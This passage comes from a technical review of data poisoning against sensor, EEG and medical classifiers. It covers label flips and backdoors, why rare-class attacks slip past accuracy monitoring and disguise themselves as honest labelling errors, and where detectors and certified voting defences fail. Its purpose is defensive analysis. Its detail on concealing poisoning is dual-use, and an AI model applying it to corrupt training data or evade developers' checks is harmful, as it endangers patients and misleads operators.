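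The heart-rhythm attack causes false alarms because its target label is atrial fibrillation. To hide the condition, an attacker would have to add the wave to recordings of atrial fibrillation and relabel them as normal. Chang and colleagues did not test this, so their result provides little evidence about missed diagnoses.

Hospitals that cannot share patient records may use *federated learning*, in which each hospital trains on its own data and sends only changes to the model to a central server, where nobody can inspect the labels. Chang and colleagues repeated the heart-rhythm attack with 100 simulated participants. In the third column of the table, every participant is assumed to have the same amount of data.

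| Participants attacked | Share of their data altered | Share of all data altered | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 2% | 22.8% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | 17.0% |
| 20% | 20% | 4% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| 20% | 40% | 8% | 60.3% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 71.0% |

The attack's success depended more on how much of each attacked participant's data was false than on how many participants the attacker controlled. Altering 5% of all data was much less effective than in ordinary training, perhaps because the server averages many updates. But the federated network was also less accurate before any attack, at 70%.

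Zahir-Ismail and Shukla (2025), in *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in Split Federated Learning*, flipped heartbeat labels in a related system, where participants train the first layers of a network and a server trains the rest. They conclude that random flips do more damage than flips aimed at one class, but like Singha and colleagues, they measure damage by overall accuracy, which does not show which attack would make the network miss dangerous heartbeats more often.

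### Backdoors in brain signals

A brain-computer interface lets a person control a device, such as a wheelchair, through electrical brain activity, which sensors on the scalp record as an electroencephalogram (EEG). Developers often train these systems on other people's recordings so that a new user needs little calibration. In *Active Poisoning*, Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2024) assume that an attacker publishes a poisoned dataset. They added small, regular pulses to 5% of the recordings and gave those recordings the label the attacker wanted. They tested the trained networks on people whose recordings were not in the training data.

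The table gives average attack success rates over four data sets. The last column shows the best of six methods for choosing which recordings to alter.

| Network | Success without poisoning | Success, random choice | Success, best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 1.8% | 82.8% | 92.7% |
| DeepCNN | 0.7% | 68.1% | 89.0% |
| ShallowCNN | 5.0% | 27.0% | 62.3% |

Jiang and colleagues counted only recordings that the network classified correctly without the trigger, so ordinary mistakes do not inflate these rates. The poisoning barely changed accuracy on clean recordings, but that accuracy averaged only 66% to 68%, compared with 50% for guessing.

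Success rates varied widely around these averages. In one data set of imagined hand movements, a 5% poisoning rate amounted to fewer than 60 recordings. When these were chosen at random, the attack succeeded 96.6% of the time on EEGNet but only 5% of the time on ShallowCNN. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the smaller network has less capacity to memorise the trigger.

Poisoning recordings that the clean network classified with high confidence worked better than poisoning recordings chosen at random. In the speech experiments by Li and colleagues, ambiguous recordings worked better, but those recordings kept their true labels. Both choices probably make the network rely on the trigger, because a clear recording has no other features that match its false label, and an ambiguous recording has only weak features that match its true label.

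*Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024) provides some evidence that the success of a backdoor depends on the number of altered recordings as well as their share. With a 5% poisoning rate in both cases, backdoors worked less well when the researchers trained on one person's data than when they combined data from several people, which gave them far more recordings. The two kinds of training also differ in other ways, so the number of recordings may not be the only cause.

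None of these results concerns a rare class. Two of the four data sets that Jiang and colleagues used were imbalanced, but the researchers discarded recordings from the larger class before training.

### Few results for rare diagnoses

Experiments that poison a rare diagnosis and report its recall in numbers are hard to find. Gerhart and Iyangar (2025) ran a related experiment in *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*. They altered images of skin lesions with Nightshade, a tool designed to disrupt the training of image generators, and trained a classifier for five types of lesion, one of them a skin cancer. They show recall before and after the attack in a bar chart, but do not state how many images they altered or how many of each type they had, so the result cannot show how few altered images would make the classifier miss the cancer.

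Medical security research has concentrated on other problems. Chang and colleagues reviewed 101 security and machine-learning articles from the previous ten years and found that 43.8% studied evasion. They warn that a few altered records could disproportionately affect rare classes in public-health data, but they did not test this.

### Hiding among honest errors

Medical labels are often uncertain even when no one has tampered with them. Two radiologists may disagree about the same faint shadow. Software that extracts diagnoses from written reports can misread them, and may do worse in some languages. Stanley and colleagues also mention poor scanners and less experienced image readers, which can concentrate errors in patients from one hospital. A deliberate change from "pneumonia" to "no finding" can look like any of these mistakes.

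Suppose a collection contains 100 X-rays of children with pneumonia, and each has a 10% chance of being labeled "no finding" by mistake. On average, 10 labels will be wrong. An attacker flips five more, and a careful review finds 15. Chance alone would produce at least 15 errors about 7% of the time, so the developers would have little reason to suspect an attack. If the attacker flipped 30 instead, the review would find about 40 errors, far more than chance could explain.

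The 10% error rate is hypothetical, and the real rate depends on the data set and the diagnosis. An attack is harder to detect when honest errors are more common, but one small enough to pass as chance may also do less damage. In the mammography experiment, recall fell by 17 points when more than a quarter of the dense Fujifilm images had false labels.

An attacker could hide more label flips by imitating a known source of error, for example by changing only borderline cases or those from one hospital. Comparing error rates across patient groups may help detect this. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025), a study of bias in chest X-ray models, found that radiologists' disagreement in CheXpert was not disproportionately high for any group. If that is normal for a collection, a high error rate in one group is worth investigating.

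A second radiologist's opinion is less conclusive than a second listener's opinion on a truck clip, because experts can honestly disagree. The original report can sometimes help. If it describes pneumonia but the label is "no finding", either the labelling software misread the report or someone changed the label later. Running the same version of the software on the report again would help tell which.

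## What test results reveal about a rare class

Developers who cannot recheck every label may hope that the finished model's test results will expose an attack. The simplest result is overall accuracy. It equals the average of the classes' recalls, weighted by each class's share of the test set:

accuracy = β₁R₁ + β₂R₂ + … + βₖRₖ

Suppose an attack lowers one class's recall from R to R′ and leaves the others unchanged. Accuracy then falls by

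β(R − R′) ≤ β

because recall cannot start above 100% or end below zero. If trucks make up 2.7% of the test set and the model stops recognising them, accuracy drops by at most 2.7 percentage points. If the clean model recognised only 80% of the trucks, the drop is at most 2.2 points.

Dahme states this bound with β as the class's share of the training set, but β should be its share of the test set. If the test set has equal numbers of six vehicle types, misclassifying every truck could lower accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, however rare trucks were in training. He also writes that the bound holds for any attack, but that is true only if the attack doesn't affect the other classes. Accuracy can fall further if the false labels also make the model misclassify buses.

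He concludes that attacks on rare classes are "provably invisible" to anyone who monitors overall accuracy. The bound is simple arithmetic, but it does not prove this, because it only limits how far overall accuracy can drop. An attack stays hidden only if that drop is smaller than the noise in the accuracy figure.

### When the drop is large enough to notice

Suppose a model scores 87.6% on 1,440 test clips, roughly the size of Dahme's test set. The sampling error, at 95% confidence, is

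1.96 × √(0.876 × 0.124 / 1,440) ≈ 1.7 percentage points

A class with a 2.7% share has 39 clips in this test set. If the model goes from recognising all of them to recognising none, accuracy falls by 2.7 points to 84.9%, which is outside the margin of error. If the developers tested the old and new models on different sets of clips, the margin for the difference would be about 2.5 points, so they would only just detect the drop.

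Testing both models on the same clips works better, because only the clips on which they disagree affect the comparison. Suppose that, besides the 39 trucks, the models disagree on 100 clips, and each is right on half of them. The old model is then right on 89 of the 139 clips and the new one on 50. A split this uneven would occur by chance about once in a thousand comparisons.

Accuracy also varies between training runs. Dahme writes that a 2.9-point drop is smaller than this variation, but the accuracies he reports for 0, 48 and 96 flipped labels differ by at most 0.2 points. That suggests the variation was much smaller than 2.9 points, although three figures are too few to be sure.

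A class with a 0.3% share has only four clips in the test set, and misclassifying all four lowers accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. The developers would need about 46,000 test clips to reduce the sampling error to that size. Comparing two models on the same clips does not help much either. Even if the models differed only on those four clips, one of them would classify all four correctly by chance one time in eight.

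All these comparisons require an older, clean model. A team testing its first model would see 84.9% and have no reason to expect 87.6%.

### How many examples recall needs

Reporting results separately for trucks makes a collapse in recall much easier to see. In the running example, the clean model recognised 40 of 50 test trucks and the poisoned one 15. The 95% intervals are about 67% to 89% for the clean model and 19% to 44% for the poisoned one, so 50 trucks are plenty to tell the two apart. Smaller losses are harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in recall from 80% to 70%, the developers would need about 290 trucks for each model if they tested the two models on different trucks.

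Showing that recall is very high takes even more examples. If a model's true recall is R, it recognises all of n independent test cases with probability Rⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives the lowest recall compatible, at 95% confidence, with a test in which the model misses nothing. The last two columns of the table show how many naturally occurring clips the developers would have to collect on average.

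| Test cases, none missed | Recall shown to exceed | Clips needed at a 2.7% share | Clips needed at a 0.3% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 92.6% | 1,400 | 13,000 |
| 59 | 95% | 2,200 | 20,000 |
| 299 | 99% | 11,000 | 100,000 |
| 2,995 | 99.9% | 111,000 | 1,000,000 |

A model that misses one truck in 14 could therefore still get a perfect score on 39 trucks. The 299-case test is also hard to pass. A model with a true recall of 99.9% has a 74% chance of passing it without a miss, and one with a recall of exactly 99% has a 5% chance. If the developers decide in advance to allow one miss, they need 473 cases to support the same claim.

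These figures assume that the cases are independent. *Advancing Biosensing Through Artificial Intelligence*, a review of medical sensing, warns that repeated signal windows or heartbeats from one patient are not equivalent to independent patients. The MIT-BIH database has about 470 annotations of ventricular flutter, enough for the third row of the table, but they all come from one person, so a model that recognised all of them could still fail on the next patient.

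Testing a subpopulation requires an even larger sample. Children make up 0.9% of the pedestrian boxes in nuScenes, so a sample would need about 32,000 pedestrian boxes to include 299 around children. Many of those 299 would show the same child in successive frames.

### Comparing the warning signs

Several summary measures give rare classes more weight than accuracy does. *Balanced accuracy* is the plain average of the classes' recalls. *Macro-averaged F1* is the plain average of the classes' F1 scores, so it also accounts for false alarms. The *G-mean* is usually the geometric mean of the recalls, so it falls to zero if the model misses every example of a class.

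The next table applies these measures to the running example. The test set has 2,000 cars, 450 buses and 50 trucks. Both models correctly classify 1,900 cars and 360 buses, and both misclassify 10 cars and 10 buses as trucks. The clean model misses ten trucks, classifying eight as cars and two as buses.

| Measure | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 92.0% | 91.0% |
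| F1, weighted by class size | 92.1% | 90.8% |
| Macro-averaged F1 | 82.6% | 69.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 85.0% | 68.3% |
| G-mean | 84.7% | 61.1% |
| Truck recall | 80.0% | 30.0% |

*A Survey of Human Activity Recognition in Smart Homes* (2021) recommends balanced accuracy for imbalanced data, but also recommends precision, recall and F1 weighted by class size. The weighted versions are a poor choice for detecting this attack, because weighted F1 barely changes in the table and weighted recall equals overall accuracy.

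Balanced accuracy becomes less sensitive to the failure of a single class as the number of classes grows. With k classes, one class can lower it by at most 1/k, which is 33 points with three classes but only about four with the 23 in nuScenes. Very small classes also make it noisy. If there are six classes and one has only four test clips, each of those clips moves balanced accuracy by about four points. *Sensor Data for Human Activity Recognition*, a 2020 benchmark of motion-sensor classifiers, reports each class's accuracy as well as the average, so readers can see which class has failed.

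Macro-averaged F1 depends on how common each class is in the test set. If the test set had twice as many trucks, the clean model's precision on trucks would rise from 67% to 80% without any change in the model. Developers should therefore compare F1 scores only between test sets with similar class shares.

The *area under the curve* (AUC, also called AUROC) measures how well a model ranks its inputs. For trucks, it is the probability that a randomly chosen truck clip gets a higher truck score than a randomly chosen clip of something else. AUC does not depend on the decision threshold, so it stays the same if an attack lowers every clip's truck score without changing the order of the clips. For example, flipping a random quarter of the truck labels multiplies every truck probability from an ideal classifier by 0.75. The system then misses more trucks at the old threshold, even though its AUC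 has not changed.

Similarly, in Kulkarni and colleagues' pneumonia experiment, flipping 75% of the pneumonia labels of patients under 20 raised that group's false-negative rate but did not significantly change its AUC. Targeting women had the same effect. The researchers warn that AUC can mask bias because clinical decisions depend on a threshold.

The developers could also measure recall at a fixed false-alarm rate. For example, they could set the threshold so that 1% of clips without a truck raise an alarm, then count how many trucks the model detects. This prevents a model from scoring well just by raising more alarms. However, if they reset the threshold for each new model, this measure, like AUC, can miss a general drop in truck scores. The drop is harmful only if the deployed system keeps the old threshold, so developers should test recall and false alarms at the threshold they will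 deploy.

### False labels and triggers in the test

An attacker who alters labels before the developers split the data also alters the test set. How much this hides the damage to the model depends on which labels are false. If the attacker flips a random quarter of all truck labels, about 12 of the 50 test trucks are labelled as cars. The other 38 are still a random sample of trucks, so measured recall falls to about 30% anyway.

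Relabelling a whole subgroup can hide a model's complete failure to recognise it. Suppose five of the 50 test trucks are refuse trucks, and the clean model recognises four of them and 36 of the other 45. The attacker relabels every refuse truck in the collection as a car, including those in the test set, and a model trained on the new labels classifies them all as cars. The test set now contains 45 clips labelled "truck", and the new model recognises 36 of them. Measured recall is still 80%, although the model misses every refuse truck. Overall accuracy does not fall either, because each refuse truck classified as a car counts as a correct answer.

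Neither Dahme nor Kulkarni and colleagues altered the test labels, so their results show what a developer with a clean test set would see. If an attacker had flipped all of a group's pneumonia labels before the split, the test set would have contained no cases labelled as pneumonia from that group, so nobody could have calculated the group's recall.

Testing with correctly labelled clips does not expose a backdoor unless testers add the trigger, which they do not know. Dahme therefore lists per-class results as a control that catches label flips but misses backdoors. However, truck recall would have exposed his own backdoor, because the network missed nearly all trucks even without the trigger. To hide a backdoor in a rare class, an attacker has to leave enough correctly labelled examples for the model to learn the class.

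### A separate, guarded test set

The best remedy for false test labels is a test set that someone else collects, labels and stores. *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (2022) advises that images from the same microscope slide never appear in both the training and test sets, and warns that using data from one hospital in both often makes a model look better than it is. It also advises developers to evaluate a system only once on a given test set. Ideally, the test set is never published, and an independent body without conflicts of interest runs the test.

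*Requirements for Quality Assurance of AI Models for Early Detection* (2025), a German paper on lung cancer screening, describes how to test a model without releasing the test cases. The manufacturer packages its software to run on the testing body's server, so the test cases stay with the testing body. The paper also cites 2022 advice from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, to draw test cases at random from a larger pool, limit how often each case is used and release only summary results. For a rare class, those summaries would have to include its recall and number of cases, because overall accuracy could be high even if the model fails on that class.

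Duplicate files are one sign that a test set is not independent. *ReuScope* (2026) compared 4,385 official test images from a competition on capsule endoscopy, in which a patient swallows a small camera, with the public data. No test file matched a public training file, but one matched a validation file that had a different label, and the test set itself contained eight groups of identical files. This kind of comparison takes little computation, but it finds only exact copies and cannot show whether two different images come from the same patient.

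Labelling is the most time-consuming part of building a new test set. If a listener needs ten seconds per clip, checking 11,000 clips to find about 299 trucks takes 31 hours, and a second listener doubles that. For a class with a 0.3% share, one listener would need about 280 hours to find as many examples.

Developers can save time by recording near a freight depot or by using a camera to pick out likely trucks. But trucks near a depot may sound different from those on the monitored road, and a camera may miss trucks at night. The developers still need a sample of ordinary traffic to measure false alarms. If they used the model under test to choose the clips, they would leave out the trucks that the model misses.

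Even a protected test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. Comparing every new model on the same clips makes small changes easier to detect, but developers can use each reported result to tune the next model. Limiting reuse means collecting more rare cases.

### What developers report

Dahme calls overall accuracy the most commonly deployed safeguard but cites no source. Evidence from research papers partly supports him. *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (2020) examined 3,867 reported results across the field and found that researchers most often summarise performance in a single metric. Some still use accuracy alone on unbalanced data.

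*Human Activity Recognition Based on Wearable Sensor Data* (2018) found no standard metric for wearable sensors; some papers reported accuracy and others F1. *Generalizable machine learning for stress monitoring from wearable devices* (2022) cites 17 papers that report accuracy, six that report an F-score and two that report AUC. *CMD-HAR* (2025) reports accuracy, F1 and G-mean for a new activity classifier. Removing one component lowered accuracy from 86% to 82% but lowered the G-mean from 0.91 to 0.74, so accuracy alone would have understated the loss in performance.

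Studies of traffic sound also differ in which metrics they report. *MVD* introduces two sets of vehicle recordings with a separate class for trucks, but its abstract gives only overall accuracy, at 92% and 97%. *Machine learning applied to acoustic based road traffic monitoring* reports precision, recall and F1 as well as accuracy. One of its methods had 96.8% accuracy but only 88.2% recall.

Medical papers often report more than accuracy. Of the 26 studies in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Identification and Diagnosis of Frailty Syndrome*, 21 reported accuracy, 15 sensitivity and 14 AUC. In *Machine learning for predicting clinical outcomes of hospitalised children*, AUC was the most common metric, reported in 23 of 26 studies.

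The public summaries of medical devices do not fit Dahme's claim. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, reviewed summaries for 691 devices. Only 4.8% gave accuracy, while 24.0% gave sensitivity and 6.2% gave AUC. The more common problem is that the summaries give none of these figures. Some devices may not classify anything, which would partly explain the low percentages.

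Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) examined 903 devices in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*. Of these, 505 had a clinical performance study, with 36.2% reporting sensitivity and 16.2% reporting AUC. A few devices combined a high AUC with very low sensitivity or specificity (the share of healthy patients a device classifies as healthy). Only 23.2% of the studies included information on age groups, so readers of most summaries could not tell whether a device fails on children.

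Reporting on patient groups has become more common. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) found evidence on fairness, such as results by patient group, in 12.8% of the summaries analysed from 2021 and 33.5% of those from 2025. These percentages are probably higher than they would be for all devices, because the researchers first excluded 586 of the 1,105 summaries because they contained no relevant evidence. Over the whole period, 130 summaries had evidence on fairness, which is 25% of those analysed but 12% of all 1,105. Manufacturers may also have tested patient groups without publishing the results.

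Even when a summary reports sensitivity, the figure may be based on few cases. Lin and colleagues found a median sample size of 300 among the devices with a reported sample size. If 2.7% of 300 patients had a dangerous condition, the study would include about eight patients with it. Detecting all eight would show only that sensitivity exceeds 69%. Manufacturers can avoid this by recruiting more patients with the condition.

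None of these surveys covers what operators monitor once a system is in use. Someone must label new recordings to calculate accuracy or recall at that stage, but not to count the model's predictions. If 10,000 vehicles pass a microphone each day and 270 are trucks, a model with 80% recall detects about 216 of them and one with 30% recall detects about 81. An operator who knows how many trucks normally use the road could notice that drop.

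## Finding altered records and limiting their effect

An operator who notices too few truck detections still has to find which of the 10,000 training labels are wrong. Several automatic methods search for altered records, but most compare a record with others in its class, and a rare class has few records. Developers can also limit the damage without finding the altered records, by training several models on separate parts of the data and combining their predictions by vote.

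### What the detectors measure

*Activation clustering* examines the trained network's internal representations. For each label, an algorithm such as k-means divides the representations of all records with that label into two groups. If one group is much smaller, the developers treat it as suspect. Among the clips labelled "car", the smaller group might be the relabelled trucks.

K-means tends to produce groups of similar size because it minimises the total squared distance between records and their group centres. In the running example, 50 of the 8,050 clips labelled "car" are trucks. Putting the trucks in their own group reduces the total by about 50D², where D is the distance between the average truck and the average car. Splitting the 8,000 cars down the middle, such as into loud and quiet ones, reduces it by about 5,100s², if the cars follow a bell curve along that line with standard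 deviation s. Isolating the trucks therefore gives the lower total only if D is more than about 10s. With 1,000 relabelled trucks, D would need to be only about 2.4s. Among the 150 clips still labelled "truck", the smaller group might be the refuse trucks, which are unusual but correctly labelled.

*Spectral signatures* finds the direction in which the representations under one label vary most, then removes the records farthest along it. If 50 of the 8,050 clips under a label are trucks and the rest are cars, the trucks add so little variation that they would have to lie about 13 standard deviations from the cars to determine this direction. The developers must also guess how many records the attacker altered, and the method removes 1.5 times that number from each label. A guess of 50 would delete 75 of the 150 remaining truck clips, all of them correctly labelled.

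*Loss-based trimming* removes the records with the highest loss, a number that measures how badly the model's output fits a record's label. Jagielski and colleagues describe two such methods, TRIM and ILTM, which alternate between trimming records and retraining the model. Unaltered examples of a rare class often have a high loss because the model was trained on few similar examples.

If an attack succeeds, trimming can remove the wrong records. Suppose the clean odds that a sound came from a truck rather than a car are 2 to 1, and the attacker changes 40% of the truck labels to "car". An ideal classifier trained on these labels gives "truck" a probability of 40% and "car" 60%. The loss is then 0.92 for a truck with the correct label and 0.51 for one with the false label, so trimming would delete the correctly labeled trucks first. SEVER, a related method, removes records that shift the model's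 parameters unusually far in one direction during training. Genuine rare examples may also do this.

*Nearest-neighbour label checks* compare each record's label with the labels of the most similar records. The defence that Singha and colleagues tested on radar gestures used 250 neighbours, which is too many for a small class. The next table shows how a check with ten neighbours would perform after an attacker flips a random quarter of the truck labels. The check flags a clip if at least six of its ten neighbours have the other label.

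| Neighbours of a truck clip | Flipped trucks flagged | Correctly labelled trucks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All trucks | 92% | 2% |
| Each equally likely to be a truck or a car | 13% | 69% |

The check therefore works well if the trucks form a tight cluster, but if they are scattered among the cars, it mostly flags unaltered truck records. Even without an attack, it would flag 38% of the trucks in the second row.

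*Confident learning* uses predicted probabilities to find suspect labels. Developers typically divide the data into several parts, such as five, and predict each part with a model trained on the others, so that no record's prediction comes from a model trained on that record. They then average the predicted truck probabilities of the clips labelled "truck". A clip labelled "car" is suspect if its truck probability reaches that average.

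This works better than a fixed cut-off of 50%. Flipping truck labels at random lowers all of an ideal classifier's truck probabilities by the same factor. The average falls by that factor too, so the method could still find the flipped trucks with above-average probabilities, perhaps half of them. In practice, the average would come from only 150 clips, and each model would train on about 120 of them. If the models had nearly stopped recognising trucks, the average might be so low that many ordinary cars would reach it. If 2% of the 8,000 cars did, the developers would have 160 false alarms alongside about 25 flipped trucks. They might also flag a correctly labelled refuse truck because the models classify it as a car.

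### Deleting what the detectors flag

Jagielski and colleagues tested trimming, SEVER, activation clustering and spectral signatures against their subpopulation attacks and concluded that existing defences have limitations. The attacker's added mislabelled images contain no trigger that could set them apart, and follow the same distribution as the rest of the data.

If a filter flags the refuse trucks as odd and deletes all 20, including those with correct labels, the model has no examples to learn from and will probably misclassify refuse trucks anyway. For a rare class, developers should therefore check the records a detector flags before deleting any.

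Correcting a flipped label also helps more than removing the record. Suppose a quarter of the truck labels are flipped. An ideal classifier then misses trucks whose odds of being a truck, under the correct labels, are between 1 and 2. If the developers delete all the flipped clips, it still misses those with odds between 1 and 1.33, because the training data now has a quarter fewer truck clips. If they correct the labels instead, it recognises every truck it would have recognised without the flipped labels.

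### Detectors on imbalanced data

Lin and colleagues measured both how well the attacks succeed and how well detectors work on imbalanced data. They used backdoors in which images from small classes carry a trigger and the label of the large class. The table shows the share of poisoned MNIST images that each of three detectors found and, in brackets, the share of clean images it wrongly flagged.

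| Imbalance ratio | Activation clustering | ASSET | SCALE-UP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.8% (10.4%) | 88.1% (38.0%) | 98.9% (17.5%) |
| 10 | 57.2% (8.9%) | 97.5% (53.1%) | 100% (56.8%) |
| 100 | 31.5% (0.8%) | 33.3% (52.7%) | 100% (84.3%) |
| 200 | 0.1% (0.1%) | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.1% (0.2%) |

At a ratio of 200, all three detectors flagged almost nothing. A developer who saw only these results could easily conclude that the data were clean. SCALE-UP was already useless at a ratio of 100, where it flagged every poisoned image but also 84% of the clean ones.

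The detectors fail for different reasons. ASSET looks for the most suspicious records in each small training batch, but when few records are poisoned, many batches contain none. SCALE-UP amplifies an image's pixel values and checks whether the prediction stays the same, as it usually does when a trigger determines it. But a model biased towards the large class also keeps its prediction for clean images, so SCALE-UP can mistake them for poisoned ones. ABL looks for records with unusually low loss, the opposite of trimming, because networks often learn a trigger quickly. On imbalanced data, it often picked out only two or three poisoned images.

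The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the older methods, because Lin and colleagues mostly used the methods' recommended settings and did not adjust them for imbalance. But the drop at high ratios is so large that better settings would have to make an enormous difference to make up for it.

### Adding noise to find triggers

Lin and colleagues propose a detector, RPP, that examines each record separately. It relies on the idea that a trigger keeps the model's answer stable, while the features of a clean image are easier to disturb. The method has four steps:

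1. The developers train a preliminary model on the suspect data, for long enough that it learns any trigger.
2. They add random noise to a record three times. For each noisy copy, they note the largest change in any class's predicted probability, then average the three changes to get the record's score.
3. They calculate the same score for a small set of records known to be clean, usually 100, and set the threshold near the bottom of these scores.
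4. They flag every suspect record whose score is at or below the threshold.

Suppose a record's car probability is 98% and falls to 96%, 97% and 95% in the noisy copies. If no other class's probability changes by more, the record's score is 0.02. If the sixth-lowest score among the 100 clean records is 0.05, the method flags the record.

The table compares RPP with three other detectors on CIFAR-10, where the trigger was a visible pattern. TED, a newer method, flags records whose representation changes unusually from one layer of the network to the next.

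| Detector | Ratio 1 | Ratio 10 | Ratio 100 | Ratio 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 97.8% | 50.8% | 39.2% | 0.0% |
| Spectral signatures | 93.1% | 35.2% | 29.7% | 0.1% |
| TED | 100% | 90.4% | 76.9% | 46.7% |
| RPP | 98.5% | 96.7% | 100% | 83.3% |

RPP wrongly flagged between 3% and 14% of the clean images in these tests. At a ratio of 200, it found more poisoned images than any of the 12 other detectors against each of ten kinds of attack, but its detection rate ranged from 42% to 83%. On ten classes from iNaturalist, a naturally imbalanced collection of wildlife photographs, it found 75% to 87% of the poisoned images and flagged 11% to 24% of the clean ones.

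An attacker who knows about the method can make it less effective. When Lin and colleagues used a weaker trigger and poisoned 10% of the data to compensate, detection at a ratio of 200 fell to 46.5%. They assume throughout that the attacker cannot alter the clean set.

### What the guarantees cover

Lin and colleagues state a limit on false alarms. With n clean records and a chosen error rate α, the method should flag a clean record with a probability of at most

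α + 1/(n + 1)

With n = 100 and α = 5%, this is about 6%. A new clean record is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking of the 100 clean scores, so it has a 6 in 101 chance of scoring no higher than the sixth-lowest.

In the main experiments, however, the false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 ranged from 5.9% to 29.6%. One likely reason is that the preliminary model trains on the suspect records but not on the clean set. Networks tend to give more stable predictions for records they have trained on, so honest training records may score lower than the clean set and trigger more alarms. The proof assumes that the two sets are interchangeable, but they no longer are after this training.

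Even a true 6% limit on false alarms might not protect a rare class. Trucks make up only 2% of the running example, so the method could flag every truck without exceeding the limit. It could also flag up to about 600 clean clips to find 50 poisoned ones. The developers could set a separate threshold for trucks, but they would have to find 19 clean truck clips by hand. Setting the threshold at the lowest score among those clips would limit false alarms for trucks to 5%, provided the clips were interchangeable with the suspect ones.

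Another stated guarantee concerns detection. According to Lin and colleagues, the method is certain to flag a record if its trigger changes the input by at least

σ[Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q)]

σ is the strength of the noise and ζ is the threshold. The model gives the attacker's class probability p when the trigger is present, and at most q on noisy copies without it. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve.

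The published proof seems to establish the converse, that the method will miss triggers smaller than a stated size. It gives a minimum value for the record's score and shows that this minimum falls below the threshold when the trigger is large enough. The score itself could still be above the threshold, in which case the record would escape detection. This problem does not affect the detection rates measured in the experiments, but it leaves them as the only evidence that the method works.

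RPP's guarantee does not cover plain label flips, because a flipped truck clip has no trigger to keep its prediction stable. RPP could find such a clip only by chance. The method also needs testing on sound and radar, since Lin and colleagues tested it only on images. Other detectors have failed on sensor data, for example against the simulated radio backdoor and one of the attacks on the spoken command "no".

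### Letting separate models vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits the effect of altered records without finding them. It uses the voting defence mentioned with the Lethal Dose Conjecture, in which k models each train on a separate part of the data. A hash function assigns each record to a part based only on that record's content, so an attacker who adds or removes one record cannot move the others to different parts.

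In the worst case, an added or removed record makes one model switch its vote from the winning class to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the result cannot change as long as the number of added and removed records is at most

(n₁ − n₂) / 2

rounded down, with one vote subtracted from the gap first if a tie would go to the runner-up. This is a *certificate*, a proven limit for one particular input. If seven of nine models answer "truck" and two answer "car", the certificate covers two changes. If all nine answer "truck", it covers four.

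Relabelling a record normally counts as two changes, because the new version could land in a different part of the data from the old one. If the hash ignores the label, as it does in Levine and Feizi's experiments, the record stays in the same part and relabelling it affects only one model. A guarantee against four changes then covers four relabelled records instead of two.

Rare classes limit how many parts the developers can use. Dahme's training set contained about 182 trucks, and he relabelled 48 of them. The table assumes that the hash ignores labels and that every model recognises the truck in question.

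| Parts | Average trucks per part | Most flips tolerated | Share of trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20 | 4 | 2% |
| 35 | 5.2 | 17 | 9% |
| 50 | 3.6 | 25 | 14% |
| 97 | 1.9 | 48 | 26% |

To withstand 48 flips, the developers would need 97 models that could each learn to recognise trucks from about two examples. With 50 parts, one or two would probably contain no trucks. In general, if each model needs m trucks, the developers can tolerate flips in at most 1/(2m) of the class. If each model needs 20 trucks, the limit is 2.5% of the class, however many trucks the developers collect.

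Splitting the training data into more parts also weakens each model when the classes are balanced. On CIFAR-10, 50 parts gave an accuracy of 70%, and at least half of the test images had a correct answer that was certified not to change if up to nine training images were added or removed. With 250 parts, accuracy fell to 56%, and the certificate for at least half of the test images covered only five added or removed training images.

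Levine and Feizi got much better results by assuming that the attacker can change only labels. Each model can then use a representation learned from all the images without labels, and needs its own part of the data only to learn which label belongs to which kind of image. With 1,000 parts, each model had about 50 labels, or five per class, yet the vote was 89% accurate. For at least half of the test images, the vote was correct and guaranteed not to change with up to 392 flipped labels, about 8% of one class.

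This version looks more promising for sensors, because developers often have plenty of unlabelled recordings. If five trucks per part were enough, they could use 35 parts and tolerate up to 17 flips, about a third of the number in Dahme's attack. But a representation learned mostly from cars may not separate trucks well, and the method assumes that the attacker cannot alter the recordings.

Levine and Feizi report certified accuracy for whole test sets, not for each class. For a rare class, developers need *certified recall*, the fraction of the class's test examples that the vote classifies correctly with a guarantee against a stated number of changes to the training data. Certified recall could be zero even when overall certified accuracy is high.

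Lin and colleagues tested the voting method on CIFAR-10 with 50 parts and nine label flips. Certified accuracy fell from 56.2% on balanced data to 26.6% at an imbalance ratio of 10 and 14.8% at a ratio of 200. At the highest ratio, each of the nine small classes had only 25 training images, so at least half of the models never saw a given small class. The test set was still balanced, so the large class made up 10% of it. If the vote was certified correct on all of that class, it was certified correct on only about 5% of the images from the other nine.

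Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) refine this approach in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*. They split the data into smaller pieces and give each piece to several models, while each model still trains on the same amount of data as before. One altered record can then affect several models, but the total number of models grows in proportion. If some of the affected models already vote for the wrong class, the attacker gains less by corrupting them, and the certificate can account for this.

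The refinement increased the share of test images with a correct, certified answer by up to 3.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on traffic signs, and accuracy on clean data stayed the same. It does not give each model more examples of trucks, so it is unlikely to change the table above much. Training also takes longer because developers must train several times as many models.

### Rechecking labels by hand

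For simple label flips in a small class, an expert who listens to the right clips may be more useful than any of these methods. In the running example, the expert can start with the 150 clips still labelled "truck", but the 50 mislabelled truck clips are among the other 9,850.

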